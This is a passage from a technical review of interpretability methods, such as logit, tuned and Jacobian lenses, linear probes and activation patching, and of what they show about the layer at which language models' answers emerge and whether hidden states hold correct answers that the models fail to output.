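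This affects the results of Gupta and colleagues, who used the tuned lens. Some of the short answers they found about halfway through Pythia-6.9B may have been predictable at that point, before the model computed them.

Neither the Jacobian lens nor the logit lens can prove that an answer is absent from earlier layers. The Jacobian lens's readings in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers were mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may fail at those depths.

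Averages over many questions may be more reliable than the emergence layer for any one question. In Gao's check, the logit and tuned lenses agreed closely on the share of late answers but less well on individual questions. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies whether open models can help explain closed ones, also found that its results at different depths changed little when a tuned lens replaced the logit lens, though this was an exploratory check on 100 prompts with a single training run.

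The token a model will output often ranks first only in the late layers, and this is the claim that holds up best when the lens changes. With the Jacobian lens, accuracy at predicting Claude Sonnet 4.5's next token rose slowly through the middle layers and then jumped in the last few. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens ranked the intermediate result 21 first at around layer 71 and 42 about eight layers later. The answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers. Activation patching placed these steps at the same depths, so their order doesn't depend on the lens. The layer at which Olmo's choice of letter became fixed doesn't depend on the lens either, because it was also found by patching.

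Gao's factual answers would need a similar check. Applying the Jacobian lens to questions that each model answers correctly could show whether the middle layers already encode the answers in coordinates that the logit lens cannot decode.

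## Can a model hold the correct answer without outputting it?

Researchers can sometimes read the correct answer from a model's hidden states even when the model outputs a wrong one. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to count the animals in a passage. A linear probe recovered the number almost perfectly, but the model was right only 14% of the time when choosing among the nine digits. In a logit lens study, most of these correct answers would appear only in late layers or not at all. Researchers disagree about how common such cases are. Part of the apparently hidden information is already in the output logits, and a probe trained on correct answers may compute some answers itself rather than read them from the hidden states.

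### Counts that the output step misses

Garcia's prompts contained a passage and a question such as "How many cats are in the passage? Answer with just the number." The passages mentioned 1 to 12 cats, with similar animals as distractors. The probe was a linear formula that predicts the count from a hidden state. Its R², the share of variation in the counts that the predictions explain, was 0.977 at the first of the model's 36 layers, 0.997 at its best layer and 0.992 at the last. R² does not measure how often a prediction is exactly right. A similar probe with an R² of 0.993 gave the exact count, after rounding, 96% of the time.

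These probes use the average of the hidden states at every mention of the animal. Choosing those positions already does part of the task, because it separates the cats from the distractors. The result from the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, is more convincing. R² also reached 0.99 there by the third layer.

The logit lens did much worse at the same positions. Garcia numbered the layers from 0 to 35 and checked whether the correct number ranked first among the numbers from 1 to 20:

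| Position | Layer | Lens accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average over mentions of the animal | 21 (best) | 23.4% |
| Last position | 26 (best) | 41.6% |
| Last position | 35 (model's output) | 38.6% |

The final accuracy is higher here than the 14% above because the prompts differed. Part of the gap between lens and probe arises because Qwen uses two tokens for any number from 10 upwards, so no single token stands for 12, the answer to about a sixth of the prompts. Lens accuracy never exceeded about 10% for passages with 12 animals, but it reached about 73% for those with one to three.

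Garcia attributes the errors to the direction in which the model stores the count. The probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the digits' rows in the unembedding matrix (the cosine was at most 0.032, about what a random direction would give), so a larger count barely changes the digits' logits. But representational drift alone could make the cosine low in early layers. A low cosine also isn't enough to explain the errors, because it was just as low (0.015) on more natural counting prompts, where Qwen gave the right number 88.7% of the time.

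Two repairs give more direct evidence:

- **Retraining the digit rows.** Garcia retrained only the nine rows of the unembedding matrix for the digits 1 to 9. Accuracy among those digits rose from 13.7% to 60.7%. When the model wrote freely, accuracy was 0%, because it produced no digit in its first eight tokens.
- **Retraining attention.** The second repair used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to existing weights, in this case in the attention of every layer. Accuracy among the digits rose to 96%. In free writing it was 83% after training on a mix of tasks and 95% to 97% after training on counting alone.

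The first repair shows that the last hidden state contained more information about the count than the original rows extracted. The second repair changes the computation before the output step, so it may also have improved how the model carries the count to the last position.

Another test separates failing to output a digit from choosing the wrong one. Doubling or tripling the length of the digit rows, without changing their direction, raised accuracy over the full vocabulary from 0% to 26.5%. Accuracy among the digits alone was 26.8% in that test, so the longer rows made the model output a digit but did not help it choose the right one. The original 0% was therefore partly a formatting failure, as when base models in Ruscio and Thompson's tests began their replies with a word other than the answer.

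In the unmodified model, the correct digit's rank in the full vocabulary was between 9 and 93, depending on the count. Only the answer "1" would typically have met Gao's top-ten criterion. In another measurement from the same paper, the median rank at the last layer was about 56,000, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

A tuned lens would not have found the missing counts either. Garcia trained one to map each layer to the final hidden state and read the digits from the result. Accuracy on four counts was 25%, no better than guessing. A tuned lens learns to reproduce the model's final state, including its errors.

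The gap did not appear on every task. On multi-step school math problems, the probe's R² was close to zero, so there was no stored answer to extract. On MMLU, retraining the rows for the answer letters lowered accuracy from 70% to 56%.

### Answers hidden by a threshold

An answer can also be present in the final logits without reaching rank 1. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether the conclusion followed in each of 1,200 logical arguments. Half of the conclusions were valid, and each of the others had one detail changed. The model answered "YES" every time.

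A probe trained on the model's hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid case scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the difference between the model's logits for "YES" and "NO", which requires no trained probe, had an AUC of 0.887.

If "YES" leads "NO" by 5 on a valid conclusion and by 2 on an invalid one, the model answers "YES" to both, but a rule that requires a lead of at least 3 separates them. Villuri and colleagues fitted one such threshold on some forms of argument and tested it on others, where accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. They moved the average lead close to zero and largely preserved the order of the cases.

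The probe's advantage over the logits shrank from 0.076 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.010 in the 4-billion version and 0.008 in the 8-billion version. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their evidence comes from artificial tasks with two possible answers, so the conclusion may not hold for knowledge of individual facts.

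In the smallest model, "NO" would never reach rank 1 at the output. A logit lens study that used a saturation or rank-1 criterion would therefore miss the model's ability to recognise invalid arguments, which the difference between the two answer logits would reveal.

Changing the threshold can't correct every error. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer with arbitrary letters, such as "B" for a valid conclusion, the AUC of its logits fell to 0.03 with one order of the options, meaning that they ranked almost every pair of valid and invalid arguments the wrong way round. The model had apparently judged the arguments correctly but attached the wrong letters to its judgments, a failure of the binding step that Wong and colleagues describe.

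### Answers that appear and are then lost

In other cases, the correct answer ranks highest in the middle layers and then drops. According to Curth and colleagues, Halawi and colleagues (2023) used the logit lens on prompts with misleading worked examples and found that accuracy peaked at intermediate layers before declining. If the examples label every positive review as negative, for instance, the correct label might rank highest at first and the label that fits the examples later. The decline would then reflect a conflict between two reasonable continuations rather than a failure to output information the model holds.

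Curth and colleagues also saw late declines in newer models when the prompts contained no misleading examples. In addition to the large drop in Phi-4-Reasoning described earlier, the total probability of all family words dipped in the final layers of almost every model they tested, and the probabilities became more spread out. They suggest that the last layers may make the model less overconfident. A late fall in the correct answer's probability can therefore be part of a general flattening that also affects wrong answers.

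In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) report a similar loss in models that process video, sound and text together. They showed eight open models film clips and asked multiple-choice questions. Some questions contained a false detail, such as calling a maroon shirt blue, and the correct answer to these was an option stating that a visual or audio detail was incorrect. Seven of the models chose that option for at most 16% of false visual details and at most 7% of false sounds.

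They divide the models into two groups by their lens readings. They say the correct answer is readable in the middle layers of the first five models below but decays before the output, while in the last three the lens shows almost nothing at any layer.

| Model | Ordinary visual questions: highest lens probability | Accuracy | False visual details: highest lens probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
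| OLA | 70% | 71% | 12% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 69% | 64% | 12% | 16% |
| Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni | 73% | 75% | 21% | 9% |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 64% | 70% | 20% | 16% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 26% | 41% | 83% | 73% |
| OmniVinci | 0.5% | 75% | 0.1% | 7% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 4% | 57% | 0% | 9% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 0.2% | 66% | 0.1% | 14% |

The figures are only weak evidence of a loss in the first group. If many correct answers appeared and then vanished, the highest lens probability should be well above the final accuracy. On false details, it exceeds the accuracy by at most 12 percentage points, in Uni-MoE, and is below the accuracy in Qwen2.5-Omni. The readings of around 70% come from ordinary questions, most of which these models answer correctly.

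The readings for the second group point to a measurement problem. OmniVinci answered 75% of ordinary questions correctly, so the lens should have given the right letter a high probability at the last layer, but the highest reading was 0.5%. The lens may have tracked the wrong token for the letter, or the measurement may have left out the last layer. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the two groups are based on this lens's readings and may not reflect stable properties of the models.

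In the second group, probes distinguished visual questions with a false detail from ordinary ones with 83% to 99% accuracy, but they did not identify the answer. Two-thirds of the examples were ordinary, so a probe that always chose "ordinary" would have scored 67%. The 99% comes from Baichuan, where the signal peaked at the second layer. Nguyen and colleagues think this signal reflects nearly raw output from the model's image and sound encoders, and they leave Baichuan out of some comparisons.

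### Hidden factual knowledge

In 2025, Gekhman and colleagues measured hidden knowledge of facts by scoring possible answers from the model's hidden states and, separately, from its token probabilities. Villuri and colleagues report that the hidden states did better by a relative 40%, for example 70% instead of 50%. The same year, Park and colleagues studied multiple-choice benchmarks and located separate subspaces for what a model knows and what it predicts. They then tried to align the two while the model was running.

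Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, report larger gaps with a simpler method. For 50 questions with known answers, they subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the correct one, and averaged the differences:

δ = average of [h(correct answer) − mean h(wrong answers)]

They then chose the candidate answer whose hidden state had the largest product with δ. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy to 67%, from 44% when they chose the answer the model gave the highest probability. On TruthfulQA, accuracy rose from 29–40% to 72–81%. The method worked best at layers 56% to 70% of the way through the model, earlier than most of the answer tokens appeared in Gao's study.

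The comparison probably overstates how much the models represent but don't output. The probability of an answer's text depends partly on its wording, so a correct answer with unusual phrasing can get a lower probability than a wrong one. The 50 questions also came from the same benchmark as the test, TruthfulQA, where wrong answers are often popular misconceptions that may share a style. A direction learned on ARC-Challenge did not work on TruthfulQA. Armstrong and colleagues take this as a sign that models represent several kinds of correctness separately, but it would also happen if each direction captured the style of its benchmark. An October 2026 listing gives the paper's title as *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests that the researchers have revised their conclusion.

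*Revealing economic facts* (2025) tested numerical knowledge in language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. A linear model trained on the hidden states and a few dozen known values often estimated economic statistics for places and firms more accurately than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. The hidden states may contain the statistic itself, or they may contain related facts, such as how urban a region is, from which the linear model learns to estimate it.

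Other studies test an easier question: whether hidden states reveal that an answer is wrong. A model could represent doubt about its answer without representing the correct one. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answers to trivia questions were correct, using features such as the output token's rank in each layer's lens reading. For Llama 2 13B, the classifier was right about 78% of answers, against 59% for always guessing the more common outcome. For Llama 3 8B, it also scored 78%, but asking the model how confident it was gave 79%.

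The benefit of hidden states often shrinks when researchers compare them with strong alternatives:

- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a detector that already used information from the output. On multiple-choice questions, AUC rose by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. In a task that depended on whether an identifier existed in a database, it rose by less than 0.005, although the detector was already nearly perfect there.
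- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt, a difference within the noise. The paper argues that a model need not represent whether its answer matches the world, whereas it must represent its own decision to refuse.
- *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted whether an answer would be correct from the first 48 tokens of a reply, before the model had stated it. A probe on the hidden states had an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for simple features of the text. A separate language model trained to read the same text reached 0.770.

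### Does the probe find the answer or compute it?

A probe trained on correct answers may combine separate pieces of information that the model never combines. Suppose a hidden state stores the numbers 3 and 4 along two different directions. A linear probe can add the two components and output 7 even if the model has not computed the sum.

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can learn without help from the representation. The researcher gives each type of input, such as each word, a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The same kind of probe then learns to predict these labels, and the researcher compares the two results:

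selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 95% on the control can memorise almost anything, so its 97% is weak evidence about the model. If it scores only 55% on the control, the real result depends more on how the model organises the information. However, a control task would not detect the probe that adds 3 and 4 itself. The control's random labels don't follow arithmetic, so that probe would score poorly on them and appear selective.

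The studies with the most detailed checks used other controls:

| Study | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Probe trained on shuffled counts | R² of −0.04, against 0.99 with real counts |
| Villuri and colleagues | Conclusion shown without its premises | AUC of 0.82, against 0.96 with them |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Classifier that sees only the question's text | 73% for visual details, 71% for sounds |
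| Nguyen and colleagues | Probe after removal of what the text predicts (without Baichuan) | 77–81% for visual details, 65–70% for sounds |

Garcia's shuffled counts follow no rule, so any probe trained on them should fail on new prompts. This control rules out a flaw in the testing procedure, but the probe could still be doing some of the counting itself. Nguyen and colleagues have only weak evidence that the models noticed false sounds, because the text alone predicted those sounds at least as well.

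Villuri and colleagues found that much of their probe's signal came from the conclusion alone, since a negated sentence often looks implausible even without the premises. The premises mattered most when the false conclusion used the same words with their roles swapped. In that case, the probe's AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

They also built a task without such cues, which was to determine whether a series of moves on a grid ended at a given point. With two or three moves, the probe on the smallest model had an AUC of 0.70, and the model's logits had an AUC of 0.59. With four to six moves, the AUCs were 0.58 and 0.54. The probe had access to the same kind of information in both versions, so its near-failure on the longer paths suggests that it was not computing the end point itself.

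Using a probe's prediction to change the output does not show whether the model itself uses the information the probe reads. When Garcia forced the model to output the digit that the probe predicted, accuracy rose to 98.7%. Nguyen and colleagues used a probe to raise the logits of the two rejection options, and average accuracy across ordinary and misleading questions rose from 38% to 53%. In both cases the probe supplied the missing information, so an accurate probe would improve the output even if the model never used that information. A stronger test is to change the hidden state itself, as Wong and colleagues did for multiple-choice answers.

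## Could effects of the output distribution produce the same pattern?

Much of the pattern could arise from how models produce their output. A model that answers correctly must rank the answer first at its last layer, so every correct answer has to reach first place at some layer. In simple calculations where no layer retrieves the answer, this often happens in the last third of the model. Common words also compete with the answer in lens readings, and some neurons in the last layer adjust the probabilities of all tokens at once. These effects better explain why answers appear late than why some appear suddenly.

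### Why every correct answer has to emerge

The logit lens reading at the last layer is the model's actual output. So if a model always outputs its highest-ranked token and answers correctly, the first token of its answer has rank 1 at that layer.

The starting point is almost as constrained. Before the first layer, the hidden state at the last position depends only on the last token of the prompt and, in some models, its position. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is" both end in "is", so both prompts give the same reading. "Paris" and "Tokyo" can't both rank first in that reading, so at least one has to rise in rank as the state passes through the layers.

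Therefore, only the timing and shape of correct answers' rise to the top could be evidence about a model's internal representations, not the fact that they reach it.

Belrose and colleagues treat each layer as a small update to a running prediction of the next token. In the simplest version of this idea, the answer's logit rises evenly from 0 to 12 over 32 layers, while the logit of a common word such as "the" stays at 9. If a is the answer's logit and only these two tokens compete, softmax gives the answer a share of

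share = 1 / (1 + e^(9 − a))

| Layer | 8 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer's logit | 3 | 6 | 7.5 | 9 | 10.5 | 12 |
| Answer's share | 0.2% | 5% | 18% | 50% | 82% | 95% |

The answer's share equals that of "the" at layer 24, or 75% of depth, and is higher from then on. It rises from 18% at layer 20 to 82% at layer 28. On a graph this would look like a sudden rise after many layers of little change, even though every layer added the same 0.375 to the logit.

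The layer where the two tokens cross depends on the common word's logit, c, the answer's final logit, a_L, and the number of layers, L:

crossing layer = L · c / a_L

If "the" stayed at 6 instead of 9, the answer would match it at layer 16. If the answer finished at 10 instead of 12, it would not match "the" until about layer 29. The emergence layer therefore depends on how strong the competing tokens are and how confident the model is at the end, so less confident predictions should emerge later.

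### Layers that add random vectors

A model's final top token would emerge late even if its layers added only random vectors. Suppose each of 32 layers adds a random vector of the same length, and each of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary has a random row in the unembedding matrix. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the squared length of their sum is about the sum of their squared lengths. The cosine between the state after layer ℓ and the final state is therefore about √(ℓ/32), and each token's logit at layer ℓ has the same correlation with its final logit.

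The highest of 50,000 normally distributed numbers usually lies about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean. At layer ℓ, the token that will eventually win typically lies 4.2 · √(ℓ/32) standard deviations above the mean, which determines how many tokens outrank it:

| Layer | 8 | 16 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the final state | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Typical rank of the final top token | 900 | 75 | 8 | 3 |

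This token emerges, by the top-ten criterion, at roughly 75% of depth in a network that has learned nothing, and closer to the output if later layers add longer vectors. If the residual stream steadily doubles in length over the last eight layers, the token typically ranks about 900th at layer 24 and 75th at layer 28.

Such a network can't produce correct answers, but it provides a baseline for measures such as saturation, which track the model's own prediction. The trained GPT-2 in nostalgebraist's test did better than this baseline, since the token it ranked first at the end was often among the top few candidates by the middle of the model.

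Lioubashevski and colleagues tested a real network close to this case, an untrained GPT2-XL. Its top four tokens also tended to settle in order of rank, possibly because of how random logits are spaced. Among many random numbers, the gap between the highest and the second highest is on average about twice the gap between the second and the third, and the gaps keep shrinking further down. Small changes in the last layers are therefore least likely to change which token ranks first.

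The researchers' classifier was also 86% accurate at identifying which rank the untrained model was settling, compared with 33% by chance. Its high accuracy on the trained model is therefore weak evidence that training creates a separate task for each rank.

### A built-in preference for common words

In the first toy model, "the" had a logit of 9 at every layer. GPT-2 has a component with a similar effect. After rescaling the hidden state, its final normalisation adds a fixed vector, b, so a lens reading has two parts:

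logits at layer ℓ = W_U · (rescaled h_ℓ) + W_U · b

The second part is the same for every prompt and every layer. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) found that in GPT-2 small this part favours common words, with a rank correlation of 0.78 between its values and word frequency.

They also compared each model's average predictions with the word frequencies in its training text. The KL divergence between the two was 0.14 for all four sizes of GPT-2. Removing b raised it to 0.83 in the small model and 0.34 in the medium one, but only to 0.17 in the two largest. The larger models must therefore match these frequencies mostly by other means.

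In the independent 2026 test of the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 small, the logit lens at layer 0 gave the model's eventual top token a median rank of 43 out of about 50,000. Removing the contribution of b worsened the median rank to 910. Much of the logit lens's apparent success at layer 0 therefore came from a preference for common tokens, which are often the right prediction in ordinary text. The same preference should worsen the rank of a rare name, because it favours the name's competitors.

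The same test included a clearer example of a misleading rank. When the author set all but the largest 1% of the Jacobian lens's matrix entries to zero, that lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ranked first across 60 prompts, all fillers such as commas and spaces.

Many newer models have no vector b. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied eight models in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, and only Pythia, OPT and StableLM have one. In five of the eight, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, a few dimensions of the last hidden state take extreme values on most inputs and favour common words, either in place of b or in addition to it.

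Pythia-12B has 36 such dimensions out of 5,120. When the researchers set all the others to zero, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 texts and used only 195 different tokens. When they set just the 36 to zero, accuracy fell from 43% to 34%, and the number of different predicted tokens rose from 7,504 to 11,116.

These dimensions favour common words whatever the context. When Pythia predicted "States", they still added about 5 to the logit of "the", but the other dimensions outweighed this by favouring "States" more strongly. In the toy model, the answer similarly has to overcome a constant advantage for "the".

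However, most of these dimensions become extreme only near the last layer. In Llama-3-8B, their size seems to come from the last MLP alone, so they can't lower an answer's rank in a lens reading at layer 20. They would instead make it harder for the answer to rank first in the final output. In Pythia-12B, the weights and bias of the final normalisation also contribute, and the lens applies those at every layer.

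This difference doesn't explain Gao's results across model families. Pythia and Gemma had the largest shares of late answers, but the Gemma model that Macocco and colleagues tested showed hardly any such preference.

### Do the first layers guess common words?

Gupta and colleagues found a much stronger preference for common words in early tuned-lens readings. They cut Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the top-ranked token at each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up over 75% of the top-ranked tokens at the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. When one of these common tokens ranked first at the first layer, a different token had replaced it by the last layer almost 80% of the time.

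Gupta and colleagues call this pattern guess-then-refine. Early layers have little information from the context, so their best prediction is a common token. Later layers replace most of these predictions with words that fit the passage.

The plain logit lens doesn't show the effect, since its top-ranked tokens in early layers were mostly outside the thousand most common. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens's failure in those layers, because rarer tokens make up nearly the whole vocabulary and an unreliable reading would usually land on one. But if only the trained lens shows a preference for common words, that preference might come from its training.

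They give three reasons to think that it does not:

- **Average probabilities.** Averaged over many texts, the tuned lens gave each token about the same probability as the model's final output did. It therefore did not overrate common tokens overall.
- **Differences between layers.** They trained the lens in the same way for every layer, but common tokens dominated only the early readings.
- **A retrained lens.** They cut the training updates for "the" by a factor of 1,000, giving it about the weight of a much rarer token. It was still the second most frequent top guess in early layers.

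The first two results would also occur if the lens relied on a default output. If the lens could extract nothing from the hidden state, its best output would be each token's average probability, which would pass the first check perfectly. The lens would also rely less on this default in later layers, where the hidden states contain more information about the next token.

The retrained lens is harder to interpret. If the reduced weight applied to the term for "the" in the KL divergence, the best possible lens would make "the" about a thousand times less likely relative to other tokens. That token should then almost never have ranked first, whatever the hidden states contained. If the reduced weight applied to positions where the model predicted "the", the lens could still learn from all other positions that "the" is a likely candidate. In either case, the other common tokens kept their full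 weight.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues give evidence for a default that doesn't depend on the input. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix left the hidden state almost unchanged, and without its learned bias the lens gave nearly the same readings as the logit lens. The tuned lens therefore predicted better at these depths because of the bias, which is the same vector for every input.

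The same may be true of Pythia, but a fixed default can't explain all of its readings. A lens that ignored the hidden state would give the same top token every time, but up to a quarter of Pythia's first-layer top tokens fell outside the ten most common tokens. Removing the bias from the Pythia lens would show how much of the 75% comes from the bias.

Under both explanations, an answer token in early tuned-lens readings competes with common words that rank highly before the lens recovers much information about the question. This also helps explain why determiners first reached rank 1 around layer 5. If the lens ranks "the" first for many prompts, its top prediction will be correct early whenever the next word is "the".

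### Last-layer neurons and confidence

If a study leaves out normalisation, the measured probability can rise sharply in late layers just because the residual stream has grown. In the first section's toy model, tripling the middle state (2, 1) would raise the top token's probability from 67% to 95% without changing any token's rank.

Normalisation removes this effect, but Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that models also use normalisation to control their confidence. Certain neurons in the last MLP write almost entirely along directions that the unembedding matrix nearly ignores. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. These entropy neurons work in three steps:

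1. The neuron adds a vector that hardly changes any logit directly but makes the hidden state longer.
2. The final normalisation divides the whole state by a larger number.
3. All the logits shrink towards one another, which makes the model less confident.

If an entropy neuron doubled the length of the toy model's final state, normalisation would halve the logits from 2, 6 and 4 to 1, 3 and 2. The probability of "Paris" would fall from 87% to 67%, but "Paris" would still rank first.

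To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the measurement while preventing the normalisation from responding. The two results barely differed for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons, much or most of the effect disappeared in the second test. They found entropy neurons in several model families, including Llama 2 7B.

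Entropy neurons could explain the late flattening of probabilities that Curth and colleagues observed, but not why an answer reaches rank 1, because these neurons barely change the ranking of the tokens.

Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency and so can change the order of the tokens. Pythia-410M's output moved closer to overall token frequencies when the model was less certain. One neuron produced this shift by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones, because the model had been predicting common tokens more often than they occur. A rare name could therefore rise in rank at the last layer because common tokens fell, even though no layer had added information about the question. The researchers did not measure how often this happens to factual answers.

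*Darkness Visible* measured how the last MLP in GPT-2 small changes token ranks at about 78,000 positions in Wikipedia text where seven neurons that usually signal predictable text were all active. At these positions, the MLP moved 7,674 tokens into first place and 3,530 out of it, which improved accuracy overall. But it also lowered the average probability of the correct next token by 2 percentage points. A token can therefore reach rank 1 at the last layer even though that layer makes correct tokens less likely on average.

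Some neurons in the last layer made factual answers less likely. For each of 20 factual prompts, the paper used an established method to find the 20 last-layer neurons that seemed most important to the answer. Switching them off raised the answer's probability by an average of 8 percentage points. Many of these neurons promoted function words such as "the" and "in", which compete with the answer for probability.

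The two papers describe some of the same neurons differently. *Darkness Visible* lists two of Stolfo and colleagues' entropy neurons among those that promote function words, and two others among those that suppress wrong candidates. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a neuron can promote function words slightly while affecting the output mainly through normalisation.

### Divided answers and calibration

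An answer can also rank low because the model divides its probability among several ways of starting the reply. Suppose a model gives 60% probability to replies that name Paris, split evenly among four first tokens: "Paris" with a space before it, "Paris" without one, "It" and "The". Each token gets 15%, so an unrelated token with 20% ranks first, although the correct answer is three times as likely overall.

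The direct evidence for this effect is limited to a few examples. On a sentiment question, the top two tokens in several late layers of Llama3-8B were "positive" with and without a leading space, which pushed the other valid answer, "negative", out of the top two. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent tokens would correct for this. If the probability is still split between them at the last layer, the tracked token may never reach rank 1, and some studies would record that as a late answer.

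Researchers can measure a model's default preference for certain tokens by giving it a prompt with no content. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal describe one such method, contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021 for tasks where a model chooses among labels. Zhao and colleagues had found that models favour labels that are common in their training text, appear most often in the worked examples, or belong to the last example. Their method gives the model an input such as "N/A", records which labels it prefers, and adjusts the label logits to cancel that preference. This raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

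Researchers could apply the same correction to a lens at every layer by subtracting the logits that an "N/A" prompt produces there. In the toy model, "the" would have a logit of 9 on this prompt too, so subtraction would reduce it to 0. If the answer's logit on the "N/A" prompt was 0, the answer would lead from layer 1 instead of drawing level at layer 24. The calibrated reading shows when the question begins to raise the answer's logit, while the ordinary reading shows when the answer overtakes every other token. Researchers would still need to set a minimum lead, because otherwise even a tiny rise would count as emergence. Calibration could also reduce the effect of a model's preference for a particular option letter.

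### Right and wrong answers follow similar curves

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, found only small differences between how right and wrong answers emerge across layers. If late emergence reflected the retrieval of a true answer, wrong answers should emerge differently. They gave five models multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets and used the tuned lens to track the probability of the option each model eventually chose. They calculated probabilities over the option labels alone and averaged the curves separately for right and wrong answers.

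Both curves rose abruptly at about the same layers. After the rise, the curve for wrong answers stayed lower, which suggests that the models were less confident in those answers. The saturation layers of right and wrong answers also clustered at similar depths.

Wrong answers did tend to settle slightly later. In the paper's table, the correlation between answering wrongly and settling late was positive for 81 of 85 combinations of model and dataset version, but below 0.3 for 58 of them. (The text gives somewhat different shares, with 97% positive and 80% below 0.3.)

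Some of this similarity is automatic, because Kim and colleagues followed the option the model finally chose, which must rank first at the last layer whether it is right or wrong. The toy model also predicts the small differences. A less confident answer finishes with a lower logit, so its curve stays lower and it overtakes its competitors later.

In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the delay for wrong answers was larger on datasets where the model was more accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest that more capable models may learn to use their layers differently when they are uncertain. But the two largest models they tested showed no significant trend. A simpler explanation, based on the toy model, is that language models may be especially confident in their right answers on easy datasets, so those answers settle earlier.

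These results agree with Da Silva and colleagues' finding that true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions begin to rise at the same layer. The layer where an option becomes the highest-ranked is therefore a poor indication of whether the model knows the right answer.

### Which findings need another explanation?

| Finding | How well output-distribution effects explain it |
|---|---|
| Correct answers rank first by the last layer | Fully, because the model could not output them otherwise |
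| Many predictions settle in the last third of the layers | Largely, since gradual or even random additions can produce this |
| Determiners appear early with the tuned lens | Largely, since common words are its default guesses |
| Probabilities flatten in the last layers | Possibly, through entropy neurons |
| Most of Gao's answers stay outside the top ten until the last layer | Only partly |
| Option letters move to the top within one layer | Poorly |
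| Copying a hidden state changes the answer only from a certain layer onwards | Poorly |

Gao's results are more extreme than either simple calculation predicts. In the random network, the final top token typically enters the top ten around layer 24 of 32, or around layer 30 if the residual stream doubles in length over the last eight layers. For most answers to enter only at layer 32, competing tokens would have to stay almost as strong as the answer until the end. Many of these cases more likely come from answers that never appeared.

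A gradual rise can look sudden on a single question, but it should look less sudden when averaged over many. In the toy model, an answer that ends at a value of 12 catches up at layer 24, and one that ends at 10 catches up at about layer 29, so their average would change slowly. But in Qwen3-4B, the average rank of the chosen letter jumped almost to 1 within a single layer. A general preference for common words can't explain this jump either, because the letters were ranked only against one another.

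Something specific must therefore happen at that layer, but it isn't necessarily knowledge retrieval. The change was similar on SuperGPQA, from 2.22 to 1.05, even though the model answered only about 40% of those questions correctly.

Activation patching gives evidence that doesn't depend on ranks in the middle layers. Copying states between runs changed Olmo's choice of letter only from layer 24 onwards. A fixed preference for common words can't explain this, because the preference would be the same in both runs.

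## Do questions with the same answer share an internal state?

In four open models, different questions with the same answer lead to similar hidden states. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked the models 2,256 factual questions with only 62 distinct answers. From about the middle of each model onwards, the hidden state usually identified the answer the model would give, whatever the question was about. Moving the state towards the typical state for another answer often changed the reply. These results are better evidence of a stable concept than a rising token rank is, but the state might represent only the word the model will output. The evidence that different models share such representations is mixed.

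### What a stable concept requires

Under the first section's definition, a model has a stable concept of Argentina if it represents Argentina the same way across questions and wordings, a general method can find that representation, and the model uses it. A stronger claim adds that other models have a corresponding representation.

A token's rising rank in the logit lens establishes none of these. A rank describes one hidden state, and very different states can produce the same rank. In the first section's toy model, the final state (1, 3) and the state (−3, 1) both rank "Paris" first, although they are perpendicular. The second state gives logits of −6 for "the", 2 for "Paris" and −2 for "city". The lens also measures states only along fixed output directions, and it doesn't show whether later layers use the information it measures. Because each model has its own unembedding matrix, equal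 ranks in two models are no evidence that their states are alike.

### Answer centroids

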